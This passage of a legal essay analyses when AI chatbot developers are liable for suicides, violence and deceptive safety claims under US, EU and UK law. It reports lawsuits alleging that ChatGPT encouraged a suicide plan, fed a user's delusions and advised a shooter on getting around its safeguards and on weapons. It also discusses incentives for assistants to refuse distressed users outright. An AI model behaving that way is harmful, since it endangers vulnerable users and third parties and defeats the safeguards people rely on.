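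Any suicides the assistant prevents count against the safer design only if that design would not prevent them. A strict refusal rule that led to three deaths for each one it prevented would therefore fail this test.

The one-in-100 figure is invented and could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. That uncertainty disadvantages whichever side has the burden of proof. In California, once the family has shown that the design caused the death, the developer must show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In states that follow the *Restatement (Third)*, the injured person must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, which is harder when little is known about the risk.

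Juries rarely see a table like this one, and a company that offers one takes a risk. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a case about a Pinto that caught fire after a rear collision, the jury heard evidence that managers knew of inexpensive improvements to the fuel system and went ahead without them. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

### Whether a safer design was feasible

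It is difficult to show which part of a language model should have been different, because a lawyer can't compare a faulty line of code with a corrected one. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that nobody can say at a precise level why a generative system chooses certain words.

The family can propose an alternative design without explaining the model's inner workings, because the alternative can be a change to the whole product. For example, a developer can route some conversations to a safer model, track warning signs across chats, check ages, or switch off memory. An expert could replay the conversation with and without such a change and count how often the dangerous answer returns. If it appears in 300 of 1,000 replays without the change and five of 1,000 with it, the family has a strong case that a safer design existed.

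Announcing a lower average error rate can hurt a company in court. In October 2025, six months after Adam Raine died, OpenAI reported that an update had cut unacceptable answers on self-harm by 65%. His parents could cite the update as evidence that a safer design was possible. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court allowed evidence of a later design change in strict liability cases. Federal courts generally exclude such evidence when it is offered to prove a defect, but may admit it if the manufacturer disputes that the change was feasible.

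The 65% figure would not prove the case by itself. OpenAI could reply that the techniques or the clinicians' advice weren't available earlier, or that the update mostly removed milder failures than the ones Adam's parents allege. A developer could address the second point if it had recorded its failures by severity, but might not be able to if it had recorded only the average, and in California it would carry the burden of proof.

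### When a rare danger needs a warning

A product with a reasonable design can still be defective if its maker doesn't disclose a danger. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), Glynn Davis took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic, developed polio and became paralysed. The risk to an adult was under one in a million. A federal appeals court held that Wyeth still had to ensure that people knew about it. Davis's chance of catching polio without the vaccine was about as small, so taking it was a real choice, and the possible injury was grave enough that he should have been able to make that choice himself.

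A New York court decided the other way on a more common reaction in *Kaempfe v. Lehn & Fink* (1964). It held that the maker of a spray deodorant that gave a woman a severe rash did not have to warn of a reaction peculiar to a tiny group. The company had sold about 600,000 units and received four complaints. That is one in 150,000, over six times the rate of the polio injury, and complaints will undercount rashes.

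The two results are compatible because the duty to warn depends on more than how rare the harm is. Paralysis is far worse than a rash, and Davis faced a decision in which the information would have been useful. The *Restatement (Third)* takes a similar approach to allergies. A maker has to warn when a substantial number of people are allergic, but the more severe the harm, the smaller that number can be.

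A user with psychosis can suffer more severe harm than the woman with the rash, and such users are probably not as rare as people with her sensitivity. A developer therefore can't rely on her case to argue that it couldn't be expected to plan for them. OpenAI estimates that about 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania while using ChatGPT. Only an unknown fraction of them come to harm, but OpenAI can't call the group unforeseeable when it has estimated the group's size.

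The wording of the warning also matters. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" describes the chatbot's average performance and gives a parent no reason to think that its safeguards may weaken during a long conversation, a problem OpenAI has acknowledged. A parent who knew that might limit a child's use or read the chats, so the parent has as real a choice as Davis did.

To win, a family must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Megan Garcia alleged that, if warned, she would have kept her son off the app, and Conway found this sufficient at that stage. This would be harder to argue for an adult who was already in crisis and might have ignored a warning.

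This duty to inform users about the product is separate from any duty to alert potential victims. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Europe: heightened risk as the defect

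The European Union has had a form of strict liability since a 1985 directive. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect, given its presentation, foreseeable use and the time when it went into circulation. The test doesn't divide defects into three kinds, so courts have had to work out how it applies to rare failures.

In *Boston Scientific* (2015), German health insurers sued to recover the cost of replacing pacemakers from a series whose seals could degrade. Evidence in the German courts put the risk of failure at 17 to 20 times the normal level. Nobody had shown that the pacemakers removed from patients were themselves faulty, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such proof wasn't necessary. Patients who depend on a pacemaker are entitled to expect a very high level of safety, so if a series has an abnormal potential for harm,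 a court may treat every device in it as defective.

The claimants' case therefore rested mainly on an aggregate rate. For an assistant, the comparable evidence would be that one version gives people in crisis potentially fatal answers many times as often as other versions or competing products do. That version could then be defective even if most of its users had received only good answers. A user would still need an injury to claim for. The insurers could claim for the surgery to replace the pacemakers because it counted as damage, but it's hard to think of an equivalent for someone who stops using a chatbot.

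English law went further at first. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people sued after blood transfusions infected them with hepatitis C. About 1% to 3% of donated blood carried the virus, doctors knew of the danger, and for part of the period no test could find the infected bags. Mr Justice Burton nevertheless held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood in every bag, because nobody had told patients otherwise. He held that it was irrelevant whether the authority could have avoided the infection. On that reasoning, an assistant that answered safely 99% of the time would still be defective for the person who got the potentially fatal answer.

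Later judges have moved away from Burton's approach. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a fractured artificial hip, the judge rejected Burton's rigid distinction between standard and non-standard products. He held that a court may weigh a product's risks against its benefits and consider whether the risk was avoidable. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), 312 people with metal-on-metal hips lost because they couldn't prove that the design failed materially more often than comparable implants. The UK Supreme Court dismissed a similar Scottish claim in *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022) after the statistics did not show an abnormal failure rate.

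These decisions make averages much more useful to a British defendant, provided the averages are comparable. Hip registries record every replacement and its outcome. Chatbot developers have no such registry, and a vendor's score on its own test would be a weak substitute.

The EU has replaced the 1985 directive with Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, even when people use it through the cloud, according to its recitals. In the EU, this removes much of the argument that OpenAI is making in California. The directive also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a psychotic episode could support a claim without any physical injury.

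Three other changes help injured people. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, which might include failure counts it never published. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. After a product goes on sale, the company remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply a safety update.

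Developers could still argue that a chatbot's advice is information rather than a product. The new directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product and give the content of e-books as an example. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and the Court of Justice held that this didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could say the same of its chatbot's medical advice, but the argument is weaker for a chatbot because the new directive expressly covers AI software and the software itself generates the advice.

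A developer can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, except in countries that have removed this defence. The defence will rarely help with a failure the developer has measured, because a published failure rate of 0.01% is evidence that the developer knew about the problem.

Deaths linked to GPT-4o will fall under the older rules because OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The new directive does not apply in Britain, which keeps its Consumer Protection Act of 1987. It is less clear that software counts as a product under that act.

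### Causation, speech and Section 230

Even a defective design leads to liability only if it caused the injury. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* says that many factors influence a suicide, so courts will have to decide causation case by case. One conversation can also raise a separate question of causation for each death. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his estate's suit proceed alongside a state court suit for his mother's estate. One reason was that the two deaths may not have had the same cause.

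Statistics about groups can help with causation. Some American courts reason that if an exposure multiplies a risk by *R*, the chance that it caused a given exposed person's injury is about

(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*.

This probability exceeds 50%, the usual standard of proof, when *R* is above 2. If a sound study found that serious failures by a chatbot made suicide 2.25 times as likely, the probability would be 56%. No such study exists, so for now families have to rely on transcripts.

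The First Amendment could end many of these cases before a jury weighs any design. AEI's article argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, in which case most claims would fail unless the text met the demanding test for inciting unlawful acts. In *Garcia*, Conway let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The free-speech group FIRE asked for an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but the court refused one in July 2025, and the question is still open.

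Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims over content that other people provide. It suits social networks better than chatbots, because the developer's own software writes a chatbot's answers. National Law Review predicts that AI companies will raise it anyway. This defence does not depend on how often an assistant fails.

### Where an average helps a developer

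When a father sued over his son's suicide, Google replied in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that its models "generally perform well" in such conversations but that AI models are not perfect. This is a claim about average performance. It might persuade a jury that Google took the danger seriously, which matters for negligence and punitive damages. It is a poor answer to a claim that the design was defective, because a design can perform well in general and still lack an inexpensive safeguard against its worst failure.

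Google would have a much better answer if it could show how rarely the version the man used gave potentially fatal responses to people in crisis, that comparable assistants did no better, and that the changes his family proposes would have prevented few deaths or caused others. A rate of that kind should count in the risk-utility test, and it could decide the case in a British court. Google's records would instead help the family if they showed that the version was unusually dangerous, or that Google had already tested a safer one.

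A low average error rate helps a developer least when a family has a transcript of a potentially fatal answer and an expert who can show that a practical change would have prevented it. The developer can then dispute the cost of the change, its side effects or the cause of the death. The assistant's success in millions of other conversations is a reason to keep selling it, but it doesn't explain why the developer didn't make the change.

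## Deciding what reasonable care requires of the developer

A family that can't prove a defect in the assistant's design may still win by showing that the company was careless. This claim is called *negligence*, and it applies to services as well as products.

The injured person has to prove that the developer owed them a *duty* of care, that it committed a *breach* by taking less care than a reasonable company would, that the breach *caused* the injury, and that the injury is a kind of *damage* the law compensates. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* explains that California courts ask whether the breach was a substantial factor in causing the harm, so it need not be the only cause.

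A breach is something the developer did or failed to do. A model has no legal duties, so a dangerous answer isn't itself a breach. The family suing the developer has to name a precaution it should have taken, such as another test, a classifier or a slower release. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, rules out the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. An average error rate doesn't identify a missing precaution, so it can't show by itself whether the developer took enough care.

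### The Hand formula with hundreds of millions of users

The best-known test for a breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that a precaution is owed when

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss.

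Suppose an assistant handles a billion messages a day at ten messages per conversation, or 36.5 billion conversations a year. Suppose also that one conversation in a billion leads to a death that a safeguard would have prevented. The safeguard costs $50 million a year, and preventing a death is worth $10 million.

| | One conversation | One year |
|---|---|---|
| deaths the safeguard prevents | 0.000000001 | 36.5 |
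| expected loss (*P* × *L*) | 1 cent | $365 million |
| cost of the safeguard (*B*) | 0.14 cents | $50 million |

Reasonable care requires the safeguard whether the developer counts per conversation or across all conversations, because the expected loss is about seven times the cost either way. It is a mistake to compare the one-cent risk of a single conversation with the $50 million cost of protecting everybody. A developer that calls the risk in any one conversation negligible must also divide the cost of the safeguard by the number of conversations.

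Having more users doesn't always strengthen the case for a safeguard. If the $50 million pays for retraining a model, a service with a hundredth of the conversations would face the same cost against an expected loss of only $3.65 million, so it wouldn't owe the precaution. If the money pays for a classifier that reads every conversation, the cost shrinks with the service, and the small developer owes the precaution too. The burden also includes losses to users. A safeguard that wrongly interrupts 1% of conversations causes 365 million interruptions a year, and at a dollar of annoyance each, these would cancel the whole benefit.

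The formula's weak point is *P*, because nobody knows how often a dangerous answer leads to a death. If the true figure were a thousand times lower than the one assumed here, the expected loss would fall from $365 million to $365,000. Hand himself wrote in an earlier case, *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), that such factors are practically impossible to quantify. California judges ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, and don't give them the formula.

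As under the British rule for industrial risks, it is easier to start with the cost of a precaution and work out how many deaths it must prevent to justify that cost. The $50 million safeguard is worth having if it prevents at least five deaths a year, and a $500,000 repair if it prevents one death in 20 years. But the British rule requires the operator to show that a precaution costs too much. In a negligence case the family has the burden of proof, so a jury that can't tell whether the precaution was worth its cost should find for the developer.

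### Industry custom and the company's own knowledge

Doing what its competitors do may not excuse a developer. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radio receivers missed storm warnings and lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Hardly any tug owners supplied receivers, but Hand still held the owners of the two tugs responsible. He wrote that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

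Industry custom is still good evidence, because it shows what is practical and saves a jury from inventing a standard. It is weaker evidence in cases about chatbots than in cases about older products, because a handful of companies set the custom while racing one another. Their practice of publishing average scores doesn't prove that averages are enough. Custom is more useful as evidence against a developer than in its defense. For example, OpenAI now lets adults nominate a contact for a crisis, so a competitor will find it hard to argue that such a feature is impossible.

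Courts usually judge doctors by the customs of their profession, but *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a case about a rare harm, is a famous exception. Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her eye doctors diagnosed when she was 32. They had not routinely measured her eye pressure, since glaucoma affects about one person in 25,000 under 40 and the profession didn't test people that young. The Washington Supreme Court held the doctors negligent because the test was cheap and harmless and the loss was grave.

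The decision is a warning to any developer that defends a missing safeguard on the grounds that it would rarely be needed. But other courts have rarely followed it, and critics fairly objected that the test would produce too many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people, doctors would have to investigate about 1,250 of them to find one case of glaucoma. A chatbot safeguard can likewise seem less burdensome than it is if nobody counts the people it wrongly flags.

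A company's knowledge can matter more than industry custom. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so a jury could expect it to have addressed the problem from then on, if not earlier. Knowledge about a particular user makes a stronger case. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed for a woman under the name Jane Doe, alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged her ex-boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. The complaint also alleges that a member of the safety team restored the account soon afterwards, although the chats named people he was stalking.

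Doe reported him to OpenAI that November. According to the complaint, the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats. Doe doesn't have his chat logs and relies partly on documents he sent her, so her account may be incomplete. If it is true, the detector's error rate hardly matters, because the detector worked and a person overruled it.

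A rule based only on what a developer knows could reward it for not looking for problems. Negligence law partly prevents this because it also considers what the developer should have known. A company whose chatbot has a million suicide-related conversations a week, and that never reads a sample of them, would have a poor excuse for not knowing about harmful replies.

### A company, a clinician or a crisis-line worker

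A jury also needs to know whose care to compare with the developer's, which is usually that of a reasonable company in the same business. This comparison suits the most important decisions, such as how long to test a model and when to withdraw it, because therapists don't make them. The objection is that nobody has a settled idea of a reasonable AI company, so jurors may treat whatever the industry does as reasonable.

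Some people would prefer to compare the assistant with a clinician, because users tell it things they would tell a therapist. Selling the product for homework and coding does not make it safer for someone in crisis. The law already holds people who claim a professional's skill to that profession's standard, so a developer that advertises a chatbot as a therapist would have little basis for objecting to the comparison.

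OpenAI makes no such claim for ChatGPT, and *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) would help it resist the comparison. The parents of a 24-year-old who died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who aren't therapists have no general duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help, partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering help. OpenAI can argue that a general-purpose chatbot is even less like a therapist than a pastor is.

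The comparison with *Nally* is limited because the negligence claim there was that the pastors hadn't done enough to get the young man help, whereas Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and helped him with his plan. A rule that protects volunteers from liability for doing too little is a weak defence for a company accused of making things worse. The worry about discouraging help still applies, since a developer that feared being held liable as a clinician would be could make its assistant refuse to talk about suicide.

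Crisis-line workers are a closer match in some ways. Many are trained volunteers who talk to strangers by phone or text, without access to their medical records. They learn to ask directly about suicide, find out how immediate the danger is, agree on steps to stay safe, and call emergency services as a last resort. Developers could test an assistant on most of these skills. In the K-Bench study, chatbots were weakest at asking the questions that reveal how much danger someone is in.

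Unlike a person who calls a crisis line, a student who makes a bleak joke about an exam has not asked for crisis support. An assistant that questioned everyone the way a crisis worker would might teach users to hide their feelings from it, and it would be intrusive. The developer could avoid most of this by applying the crisis worker's standard only after clear signs of danger, but the assistant would then miss people who show their distress indirectly.

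It is probably best to judge the developer's decisions as those of a company, and to use crisis-line practice as evidence of what a safe answer looks like. Under all three comparisons, a low average error rate is a limited defence, because good answers to other people do not make up for carelessness towards one person.

### Duties to people the user may hurt

Some of the victims never used the chatbot. American law doesn't generally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's violence, unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the attacker, or helped create the danger.

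*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) established the best-known special relationship. A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police questioned the man and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A later California statute limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

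OpenAI relies on that limit in the lawsuits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, but she opened another, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that staff had debated alerting the police after she described scenarios involving gun violence, but decided not to. The province alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to alert the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

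In a motion that became public in December, OpenAI argued that it doesn't have a therapist's special duty to warn. It has a good point about *Tarasoff* itself, because a user isn't a patient and someone who describes violent scenarios doesn't necessarily name a victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had told officials he would kill some child in his neighbourhood. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because nobody could identify which child.

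The families' case doesn't depend entirely on a duty to warn, because they also allege that OpenAI aided the shooter. The Canadian Press cites reports in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised her on how to get around its safeguards and improve an ammunition device. If a company's own product made an attack more likely, the ordinary duty not to put others in danger could apply without any special relationship. The question would then be whether OpenAI took reasonable care over what ChatGPT wrote, as well as in responding to what its staff knew.

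OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. It counts more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 recommendations to seek professional help. These totals have the same weakness as the referrals in the Raine case, since the chatbot could have refused 1,800 times and still given a few answers that helped her. With totals this high, a company might also have noticed her.

Another part of OpenAI's account is better evidence in the company's favour. Bot Mutiny reports that, after several safer responses, Van Rootselaar allegedly wrote that she disliked the newer versions and would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then reportedly fell by more than 90%. If so, ChatGPT may have played a smaller part in the shooting. It would also mean that a careful developer can lose a dangerous user to a less careful one, which is a reason for rules that bind the whole industry.

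OpenAI's case looks stronger in the lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting of April 2025, which killed two people. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, says ChatGPT contributed to the attack. Prosecutors say the chatbot advised the accused man on timing, location and weapons, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Law360 reports its reply that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. This is more plausible here than in the Tumbler Ridge case, because the public accounts mention no similar ban or staff debate. But the reply deals only with warnings, and Joshi also blames "unsafe product conditions" in her complaint, quoted by CyberScoop.

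A duty to report dangerous users could satisfy the Hand formula even if nearly all reports were mistaken. Suppose one reported user in 1,000 would otherwise kill eight people, and the police stop half of such attacks. If a life is valued at $10 million, each report prevents an expected loss of $40,000, which is probably more than a police visit costs. If only one in 100,000 would attack, the expected loss prevented falls to $400, and the fear and danger that mistaken visits cause could easily outweigh it. The case for a duty is therefore much stronger when trained staff have reviewed an account than when an automated system has only flagged it.

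No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI owed a duty to the victims of either shooting. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company also wants the Tumbler Ridge cases moved to Canada, arguing that British Columbia's courts are best placed to judge the province's law and policy. If the cases moved, *Tarasoff* would not bind the Canadian judge.

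### What the chatbot statutes require

Legislators have started to write some duties down. The main state laws on *companion chatbots*, which can keep up a human-like relationship with a user, contain these duties on suicide and self-harm:

| Law | In force | Main duty | Enforcement | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, with referrals to crisis services | anyone injured by a violation can sue | process, plus a yearly count |
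| New York, General Business Law, article 47 | November 2025 | maintain a protocol of reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, with referrals | attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | process |
| Washington, HB 2225 (passed 2026) | January 2027 | maintain a protocol for detecting and responding to self-harm and suicidal thoughts | attorney general and private suits | process |
| Oregon, SB 1546 (passed 2026) | January 2027 | maintain a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm | private suits | process |

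None of these laws sets a permitted rate of dangerous answers, and none makes a company liable simply because a user died. SB 243 comes closest to requiring an outcome, because it requires operators to maintain a protocol "for preventing" harmful content. A family could argue that a protocol that repeatedly failed doesn't meet that description. The operator would answer that the law requires it to maintain a protocol, not to succeed every time. The operator's reading fits the words better, but a company that knew its protocol didn't work would have trouble relying on that reading.

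A general-purpose assistant may also fall outside these laws. California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT retains information about users, and many confide in it, so it probably meets this definition, although OpenAI could dispute that.

From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, along with their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals has no denominator and is as ambiguous as the count in the Raine case. The state could learn much more by also asking operators for the number of users at risk and the number of potentially fatal answers found in a random sample.

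SB 243 lets an injured person claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. California courts also presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. Complying with the law doesn't prove that a developer took reasonable care, which may require more than the legal minimum. A developer whose chatbot displays a helpline number and then endorses a suicide plan may have followed much of its protocol and still been careless.

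### Safety claims as deception

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims of safety for harmful products. They also object to its description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Suing over the company's statements avoids much of the argument over individual deaths.

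Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Texas followed on 23 October. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models. California's attorney general sued in November over a cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental agents, not over conversations with users.

A deception claim depends on what a company led consumers to believe, so a state need not prove that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide. This makes general statements risky. If a company calls its chatbot safe, a parent may reasonably take that to cover suicide, and a 99.9% average wouldn't make the statement true for the cases the parent cares about. Even a precise figure can mislead if a company misstates what it measures. The 91% in OpenAI's October 2025 announcement was accurate for its test, but advertising it as the share of real users who get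 a good answer would be false.

The dispute is partly about whether the public has to accept some failures. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Sam Altman's remark that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Bird answered that the attorneys general refuse to accept that. OpenAI said in a statement on the suits that "no system can be perfect" (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

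OpenAI is right that no assistant will be free of failures, and a state that required perfection would force assistants off the market. But people can't accept a risk that nobody has described to them, so a company that wants the public to tolerate rare failures should describe how grave they are and who is most exposed. The fact that some failures are unavoidable also doesn't show that OpenAI took the precautions it could.

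The penalties also depend on what a court counts as one violation. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The total would be $1 million if the court counted 100 misleading statements, but $10 billion if it counted each of a million users who relied on them.

Developers may respond by publishing less, since a company that makes no safety claims can't make a false one. The public would then lose figures like those of October 2025. The states can reduce this risk by also treating silence about a known danger as deceptive, and Iowa accuses OpenAI in its petition of failing to give proper warnings. Courts could help by distinguishing vague assurances from published test results whose limits are clearly stated.

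### Proposals for a new liability rule

Existing law leaves a developer unsure whether its assistant is a product, which country's law will apply, and whose care a jury will compare with the developer's. Four proposals would settle some of these questions, and each treats the average error rate differently.

The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people and attorneys general could sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or an unreasonably dangerous product. The bill sets no acceptable error rate, so a system's error rate would matter only as evidence of risk, as it does under state law. Critics worry that developers would face years of lawsuits before anyone knew which designs were acceptable. But developers already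 face those lawsuits, and under the bill courts would no longer have to decide whether software is a product.

The law professor Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes strict liability for certain AI harms, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages even for companies that acted without malice. His main concern is disasters so large that no company could pay for them, so he would raise the damages in smaller cases that nearly became such disasters.

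A related argument applies to single suicides, because most families never discover the transcript. Suppose an assistant contributes to ten deaths a year, and one leads to a successful claim for $10 million. A safeguard that costs $50 million and prevents all ten would save the company only $10 million in damages, although it would prevent $100 million of harm. Multiplying the damages by ten would correct this. Insurers would also have reason to demand failure rates by severity, since they couldn't set a sensible premium from an overall average.

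Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the deaths it causes and earn nothing for the suicides it prevents, so it might protect itself by refusing to talk to anyone in distress. That temptation would remain even though, as Weil's defenders can point out, a family would still have to prove causation. Limiting strict liability to answers that endorse or assist a suicide or an attack would be safer, because a developer would then gain little by refusing ordinary conversations about despair.

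A *safe harbour* would offer developers legal protection in return for outside scrutiny. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, giving them a legal advantage if someone sued them for an injury. This could encourage small companies to adopt good practices without waiting for a court to define them. But developers might look for the most lenient certifier, and a certificate based on a 97% average might protect them against claims over the worst 3%. The state could withdraw approval from lenient certifiers. More importantly, it could end a developer's protection as soon as the developer learned of a potentially fatal fault and failed to act.

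A fixed numerical threshold would be the simplest rule for a jury to apply. For example, the law could allow at most one potentially fatal answer per 1,000 conversations with people at high risk, a rate that is demanding but still testable. The threshold would share the weaknesses of a regulator's limit, including the risk that companies treat every failure below it as permitted. Legislators could reduce that risk by having courts presume that a developer that exceeded the threshold was negligent, while still requiring one that met it to show that it took reasonable precautions against the failure that hurt someone.
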